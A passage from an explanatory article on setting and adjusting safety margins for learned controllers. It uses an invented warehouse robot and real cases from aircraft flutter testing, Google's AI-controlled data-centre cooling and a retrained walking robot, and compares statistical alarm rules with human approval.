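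However, the margins did not reliably bound the error. With SCOD, the range around the estimated distance contained the true distance only 21% of the time, so the absence of collisions doesn't show that the margin was statistically valid. The results also depended on how strictly the program filtered the calibration measurements, because it discards those with unusual uncertainty scores before computing the largest ratio. When the researchers relaxed this filter until it removed almost nothing, the car with SCOD got stuck in 72% of runs.

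The method also fails if the uncertainty score stays low when the estimate is wrong. This happened in Cao and Bansal's slippery-car test, where the networks agreed with each other despite the error. Yun and Azizan ran both of their tests in simulation, with a single stationary obstacle. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* describes uncertainty-triggered intervention in robotic manipulation as immature and lists this among the field's persistent gaps. The warehouse robot can reasonably slow down when its uncertainty score is high, but a low score can't justify reducing the margin.

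### A monitoring rule for the miss rate

To catch errors that do appear in the scores, the engineer can count the misses in the last 20 stops. If the miss rate is 5%, four or more misses have a 1.6% chance of occurring, so four is a reasonable alarm threshold. The next table shows how often one group of 20 stops would set off the alarm at other miss rates.

| True miss rate | Chance of four or more misses in 20 stops |
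|---|---|
| 5% | 1.6% |
| 10% | 13% |
| 20% | 59% |
| 40% | 98% |

The rule detects a sudden failure well but is slow to detect a doubled miss rate like the one that followed the increase in speed.

The 1.6% applies to a single check. Over 1,000 stops, split into 50 separate groups of 20, the chance of at least one false alarm is 55%. If the program checks the latest 20 stops after every stop, as it should to react quickly, the chance rises to about 88%. A robot with a valid margin would then have a false alarm about every 500 stops.

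The engineer can accept this if an alarm only makes the robot drive more cautiously for a while. For decisions with larger consequences, such as taking a whole fleet out of service, a betting test is more suitable because repeated checks don't invalidate it. The program now bets that the miss rate is above 5%. It starts with a capital of 1 and multiplies it after each stop by

1 + 1.05 × (Y − 0.05),

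where Y is 1 for a miss and 0 for a clean stop. A miss roughly doubles the capital, and a clean stop reduces it by about 5%. If the true miss rate is at most 5%, the chance that the capital ever reaches 20 is no more than 5%. If the rate has doubled to 10%, the capital reaches 20 after about 145 stops on average.

After a long run of clean stops, however, the capital is almost zero, and the test reacts slowly to a new fault. A hundred clean stops reduce the capital to 0.005, and it would then take about 12 misses in a row to raise it to 20. The engineer can start a new test every week, but each new test adds to the total chance of a false alarm, so it needs its own share of the error budget.

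### Returning to the earlier margin

When the alarm goes off, the robot should return to its 0.55 m margin immediately, even if nobody has found the cause yet, because waiting could lead to a collision, while an unnecessary return only slows deliveries. The software should therefore store the initial margin permanently.

The software must also store the conditions for which the margin was computed. The 0.55 m margin was for a speed of 2 m/s, and the same protection at 2.5 m/s would require 0.86 m. If the software restores the margin but leaves the speed limit at 2.5 m/s, the robot will have less protection than it had on its first day. The software should restore the speed limit, permitted loads and controller version together with the margin.

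The switch may also happen while a robot is approaching a rack. With a margin of 0.30 m, a robot driving at 2 m/s can get within 1.4 m of the rack before it starts to brake. With a margin of 0.55 m, braking has to start at 1.55 m, so no plan can satisfy the new margin. The filter must then brake immediately instead of reporting that it has no solution.

Reducing the margin again should take longer than enlarging it. The engineer first looks for the cause, then runs a new promotion test that uses only stops made after the repair. If earlier clean stops counted toward the test, the robot could go straight back to the margin that had just failed. A second alarm with the same candidate margin is strong evidence against that margin, and the engineer should not test it again unless the robot or its environment changes.

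Han and Feng (2026), in *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation*, propose a way to decide when a controller can become less cautious after deployment. The controller estimates hidden properties of its environment from recent experience. It starts with a cautious risk level and adjusts that level according to how accurate the estimate is. But their formulation assumes that the real environment stays fixed, so it doesn't cover later changes such as brake wear.

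### When to use the fallback controller

The initial margin is not always enough. If one stop overruns the prediction by more than 0.55 m, or if there are four misses in 20 stops after the margin returns to 0.55 m, the engineer can no longer rely on any margin computed so far. The robot should then switch to its fallback controller. It should also switch when two sensors disagree about the distance to an obstacle, or when a check like the one by Fisac and colleagues gives the current model a low probability.

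The warehouse robot can fall back to driving at 0.5 m/s. Even if the deceleration drops to 1.0 m/s², the robot then stops within 13 cm, only 6 cm more than predicted. If the distance sensor is at fault, the robot should stop where it is, because driving slowly isn't enough. Stopping isn't safe for every machine, since a drone that cuts its motors falls. The engineer therefore has to choose a fallback for each machine and test it before first reducing the margin.

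### When the margin stays too large

If engineers enlarge the margin after every alarm and hesitate to reduce it, the machine may become useless. A robot with a margin of 0.55 m and only 0.60 m of clear floor ahead can drive at no more than 0.45 m/s. With less than 0.55 m of clear floor, it can't move at all. Staff who have to free a stalled robot several times a day may switch off its safety filter, which leaves it with no margin.

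A large margin can also cause the errors that seem to justify it. In a test by Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues, a simulated quadcopter had to fly between columns with a radius of 2 m. An initial error bound of 2.0 made it try to fly around the whole group of columns. The quantile from those flights, 0.671, became the next bound, and with it the quadcopter entered the passage but repeatedly braked and got stuck. The sharp changes in speed increased the effects of damping, which the model ignored, so the measured errors stayed larger than they would have been in smooth flight.

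A bound computed once from the early flights therefore left the quadcopter stuck. The update rule kept recalibrating the bound. As the bound fell, the flight became smoother and the errors decreased. After several episodes the quadcopter could fly through the passage while keeping the required distance from the columns.

An excessive margin shows up as long idle times, frequent manual overrides and too few misses. If the true miss rate were 5%, the chance of 200 stops without a miss would be less than 1 in 25,000. Such a record shows that the margin is larger than the target requires, but it doesn't show which smaller margin would be right. The engineer can then test several smaller margins on the logged scores, or set a separate margin for each area so that wet conditions at a loading door don't slow the robot in a dry aisle.

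The engineer should also give staff a safe way to deal with a stalled robot. For example, a button could let someone walk beside the robot and steer it at 0.5 m/s while the filter stays on. If the software logs each use of the button with the place and load, the engineer can see where the margin causes the most trouble and test a smaller one there first.

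## How it has been done with aircraft, cooling plants and walking robots

The warehouse robot is invented, but engineers have faced the same problem with real machines. Flight-test teams have the longest record.

### How flight tests extend an aircraft's speed range

An aircraft that flies too fast can begin to flutter. The air bends or twists a wing or tail, the movement changes the air's forces on it, and above a certain speed each oscillation is larger than the last, often until the structure breaks. *A Historical Overview of Flight Flutter Testing* (Kehoe, 1995) describes how engineers learned to approach that speed more safely.

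Early test pilots flew a new aircraft to its maximum speed to see whether it was stable. In 1935, Von Schlippe carried out the first formal flutter test in Germany. He shook an aircraft in flight at progressively higher speeds and plotted the strength of its response, because a steep rise would mean flutter was near. Engineers tested several German aircraft this way until 1938, when a Junkers JU90 fluttered and crashed during testing. The probable causes were equipment that shook the aircraft too weakly and instruments that measured the response poorly.

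From the 1950s, test teams increasingly held the aircraft at a steady speed, shook it, analysed the response and only then cleared it for the next higher speed. This takes a lot of flying. A shaker had to run through a range of frequencies 489 times to clear the basic F-14 fighter, and 177 times to clear the Gulfstream III business jet.

#### The margin in the certification rules

US rules also require a margin beyond the speeds the aircraft was designed for. *Aeroelastic Stability Substantiation of Transport Category Airplanes* (2024), guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration, explains how manufacturers of large aircraft can meet these rules. The aircraft must be free of flutter at every speed up to 15% above its design dive speed. If that speed is 400 knots, the limit at the same altitude is 460 knots. Air forces grow with the square of the speed, so they are about 32% greater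 at 460 knots than at 400.

Test pilots don't have to fly into this margin. They fly up to the highest speed to be demonstrated in a dive, while engineers check for any large and rapid drop in damping, the rate at which oscillations die away. For higher speeds, engineers rely on calculations, supported by tests of wind-tunnel models and vibration tests on the ground.

In the mid-1940s, regulators used research by the Army Air Corps to set the first margin, a factor of 1.2 on airspeed. A later amendment revised the margins and added to the list of failures a manufacturer must consider. The present 15% margin applies to every large aircraft, however well its flight tests go. Flight data therefore permit higher speeds but, unlike the warehouse robot's promotion tests, don't reduce the margin.

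The rules also set a much stricter standard for failures than the robot's 5%. A manufacturer can leave out most combinations of failures only if each would occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Counting failures can't establish a rate that low, because 95% confidence would require about 3 billion flight hours without the failure. The manufacturer has to analyze the design and its parts instead.

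#### The X-56A

*Flying Beyond Flutter with the X-56A Aircraft* (Schaefer, Suh and colleagues, 2023) describes the test programme for a 525-pound research aircraft with very flexible wings. A model with 325 state variables predicted that the aircraft's pitching motion would couple with the bending of its wings and cause flutter.

NASA's team started at 60 knots and raised the speed in steps of 10 knots, then in steps of 5 knots once it was within 10 knots of the predicted flutter speed. The team ran a fixed series of tests at each new speed.

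1. A quick movement of the outer control surfaces shook the aircraft, and engineers on the ground estimated the damping with the controller switched on. The damping ratio had to be above 0.04, which means that each oscillation was at least 22% smaller than the one before.
2. The pilot made a set of climbs, descents and turns, and judged whether the aircraft responded predictably.
3. After the flight, engineers computed how much stronger or later the controller's response could become before the aircraft was unstable. The limits were 3 decibels, a factor of about 1.4 in strength, and 30 degrees of delay. If the aircraft fell short, or if the trend suggested that it would at the next speed, they retuned the controller.
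4. Further test signals gave the data for a simpler model of the aircraft, which the engineers used to update the predicted flutter speed.

The FAA's guidance sets no minimum damping for flight tests, so the research team had to choose its own. For the control system, the guidance is a gain margin of at least 6 decibels (a factor of 2) and a phase margin of at least 60 degrees. The team accepted half of each, 3 decibels and 30 degrees.

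To predict the flutter speed, the engineers combined the frequencies and damping of the two motions into a single number that falls to zero when one of the motions stops dying away. They plotted this number against speed, fitted a curve and extended it to zero. The prediction was far off when they had data only from low speeds, but it was accurate to within 1 knot once the tests reached 10 knots below the flutter speed. This supports taking smaller steps near the limit, although the team could measure the accuracy only afterwards.

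Over 31 flights, the X-56A's permitted speed rose from 60 to 120 knots. Flutter began at 111 knots with little fuel and 114 knots with a lot, so the aircraft flew above its flutter speed, whereas ordinary flight tests stay below it. The controller actively damped the oscillation, and switching the controller off above the flutter speed was itself dangerous.

The team briefly froze all the control surfaces to confirm that the controller was suppressing flutter. The first freezes lasted one oscillation, and later ones lasted three or four. At about 2 knots above the flutter speed, the movement was close to the test limits by the third oscillation, so the team did not take these tests any further.

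A step-by-step method also depends on a safe first step. Lockheed Martin had already lost the first of the two X-56As in an accident on the aircraft's first take-off with the flexible wings.

NASA still works this way with the X-59, an aircraft meant to fly faster than sound without a loud boom. According to NASA (2026), the first block of flights reached Mach 0.95, or 95% of the speed of sound, and the team reviewed its progress in late May before going supersonic. The first supersonic flight reached Mach 1.1. Days later the aircraft flew at its target of Mach 1.4 and 55,000 feet (dpa-AFX, *X-59 Reaches Speed, Altitude For Future Quiet Supersonic Flights*, 2026).

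#### Where flight tests can go wrong

Kehoe questions the usual practice of extrapolating damping from one test point to the next, because damping can fall suddenly. On a KC-135 with modified wingtips, it fell gradually and the engineers stopped in time, but they might not have had enough warning of a sudden drop between two test points. Kehoe considers the acceleration between points the most critical part of the test, because engineers then watch the sensor traces and rely on experience, without a numerical analysis.

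A test can also miss flutter if it disturbs the aircraft too little. In 1986, a Transavia PL12/T-400 showed no flutter in tests that used control movements and ordinary turbulence. On a later flight in rough weather, its rudder and tail boom oscillated violently. The earlier tests revealed little about how the aircraft would behave in rougher air, just as the warehouse robot's stops with light loads reveal little about its stops with heavy loads.

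### A statistical warning for test pilots

*Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (Feldman, Harp and colleagues, 2025) uses conformal prediction to set the threshold for warning a pilot to abandon a manoeuvre. Like the driving alerts by Luo and colleagues, the method limits the share of dangerous cases in which no warning comes in time.

The test manoeuvre is a rudder doublet, in which the pilot applies rudder one way for a second, then the other way for a second. For each run, the simulator picks random values for the aircraft's uncertain properties. A run counts as unsafe if the sideways acceleration reaches 0.5 g, half the acceleration of gravity.

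1. It simulates the manoeuvre until it has 50 unsafe runs, along with however many safe ones occur on the way.
2. It fits a linear model that uses the last three measurements, 0.05 seconds apart, to predict the aircraft's state 0.25 seconds ahead.
3. It compares the predicted state with the safe and unsafe examples. The score is the squared distance to the nearest unsafe example minus the squared distance to the nearest safe one, so a low score means danger.
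4. It sets the threshold so that the share of unsafe runs without a warning 0.25 seconds ahead is at most a chosen rate.

With 50 unsafe examples, the lowest rate it can guarantee is 1/51, or about 2%. A lower rate requires more unsafe runs.

Feldman and colleagues built the monitor from ten data sets and tested it on 500 simulated runs. The rate of missed warnings stayed within the chosen limit, and the monitor usually gave no warning in safe runs. It did better than a version without the prediction step. But a simpler score, the predicted sideways acceleration, separated safe from unsafe runs at least as well. The nearest-example score is therefore more useful where engineers can recognise a dangerous flight afterwards but can't reduce the danger to one measured quantity.

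The study shows how a first threshold could come from simulation, but it covers none of the later steps. The guarantee assumes that the real aircraft's properties are another draw from the simulator's distribution, and the method doesn't enlarge the threshold in case they aren't. The threshold is also fixed before the flight. Feldman and colleagues suggest prediction models that adapt during flight as future work. A warning of 0.25 seconds is very short for a human pilot, since reacting to a simple signal takes about that long.

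### Google's cooling plants

In 2016, Google and its AI company DeepMind developed a program that recommended settings for the fans, pumps and chillers that cool Google's data centres. Managers decided whether to follow each recommendation. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018), this cut the energy used for cooling by about 40%. DeepMind gave the same figure for the cut in the cooling bill.

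In 2018, Google let the program control the cooling directly at several data centres. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, explain that the operators had asked for this. The operators had learned useful practices from the program's recommendations, such as spreading the load over more equipment, but carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision.

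Every five minutes, the program collects readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predict how possible settings would affect energy use and temperature. The program discards settings it has low confidence in, then chooses the ones that should use the least energy within the operators' safety limits. The plant's local control system checks the choice against its own limits before carrying it out. If the program violates a limit, control passes automatically to a neutral state. The operators can also switch at any time to the fallback controller, which is the set of ordinary rules that ran the plant before.

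When direct control began, the engineers deliberately restricted the program to a narrower operating range, which served as the initial margin, and accepted smaller energy savings. Compared with before, the plants used 12% less energy per unit of cooling at launch and around 30% less nine months later.

Gamble and Gao attribute the growth to training data, which rose from roughly 12 million examples to more than 80 million over the same period. However, they compared the plants with their own past, not with similar plants that ran without the program, so the growth could have other causes. The season could be one, because the nine months included a winter and an operator said the program had learned to use winter weather to make colder water.

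Unlike the robot's procedure, this one involved no switch from simulated to real data, because the networks learned from the plants' operating records. The limits also stayed fixed, and the savings grew because the program made better choices within them. Gamble and Gao described widening the limits as a plan for when the technology was more mature. The case is therefore evidence that a controller can improve a great deal while its safety margin stays the same.

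The difference between the earlier system's 40% and the later system's 30% isn't a reliable measure of how much the narrow range reduced performance, because the two figures may cover different plants and periods.

### Retraining a walking robot

In walking robots, by contrast, the controller changes continuously and no person approves the changes. *SLowRL* (Daneshmand, Omar and colleagues, 2026) trains a controller in simulation and then retrains it on a real four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2.

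The first part limits how much of the controller can change. Each layer of its neural network contains a table of numbers called weights, and ordinary retraining adjusts all of them. SLowRL leaves this table unchanged and adds a correction, computed by multiplying one column of numbers by one row. For a 256 by 256 table, it adjusts 512 numbers instead of 65,536. In the paper's networks, this reduced the number of adjustable values by about 99%. The correction starts at zero, so the robot begins with the behaviour it learned in simulation.

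The second part is a safety filter that monitors the robot's state at every time step and overrides the controller if it predicts, for example, that the body will tilt too far. The third part is the recovery policy that then takes over, and its only task is to return the robot to a stable standing position. Daneshmand and colleagues trained this policy in simulation with varied masses, friction and pushes.

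They compared SLowRL with ordinary retraining, which adjusts every weight, on a trot and a forward jump. The table gives the number of falls and other mechanical failures per training run, averaged over four runs.

| Method | Trot | Jump |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retraining, no filter | 14.25 | 69.0 |
| Ordinary retraining with the filter and recovery policy | 7.5 | 17.5 |
| SLowRL | 0 | 2.0 |

The filter and recovery policy prevented about half of the failures in the trot and three quarters in the jump. Limiting how far each controller update could change the robot's behaviour prevented most of the rest. The update rule by Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues addresses the same problem by allowing for changes in behaviour when it sets the margin.

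The starting controller was deliberately fragile, so the failure counts can be used to compare the methods but not to predict how often a normal robot would fall. The paper reports a zero failure rate for SLowRL, which is true of the trot but not the jump. The paper doesn't specify whether the counted failures happened on the real robot or in a simulator.

The paper's main result, a 46.5% reduction in training time, comes from moving the controller from one simulator to another. The reduction was 38% for the trot and 55% for the jump. The real-robot result covers only the jump. In 60 minutes of training, SLowRL raised the average reward from −19 to −7, while ordinary retraining with the same filter levelled off near −15. The robot's foot contacts also became 9% more consistent. A laboratory motion-capture system measured the robot's position and speed, which a robot at work would usually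 have to estimate from its own sensors.

People set the limits of the safe region by hand, and Daneshmand and colleagues don't report reducing any margin in them as data arrived. They found that learning the region in simulation often didn't work, because the learned boundaries didn't match how the real robot touches the ground. They want future robots to learn the region on the real machine, but the robot would need a way to find the region's edge without falling. The warehouse robot's engineer faces the same data dilemma on the first day.

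### Human approval and automatic adjustment

The aircraft teams approved every increase in speed, while Google's program and the walking robot made their own decisions within limits that people had set. None of these systems widened its own limits, whereas adaptive conformal inference would do so after every clean stop.

The pace of the decisions partly explains the difference. The X-56A's team could analyse each test point because it needed only 31 flights. A cooling plant's operator would have to approve 288 decisions a day, at one every five minutes. A walking robot corrects its balance many times a second, so nobody could approve each correction.

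A person who approves each step can use information that the score leaves out. The X-56A's pilot judged whether the aircraft was predictable to fly, and its engineers held back when they expected problems at the next speed, even if the current one was fine. But human approval has no stated error rate. Reviewers can also tire, and they may have only a few seconds to react between test points. An automatic rule responds immediately and applies the same standard every time, but it covers only the errors that its score measures.

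The software and the engineer can share the work on the warehouse robot. The software can enlarge the margin or switch to the fallback controller without approval. To reduce the margin, it can run the promotion test and send the result to the engineer for approval, along with the loads, speeds and floors that the test covered. Going from 0.55 m to 0.30 m in steps of 5 cm takes only five approvals, so the extra check adds little time.
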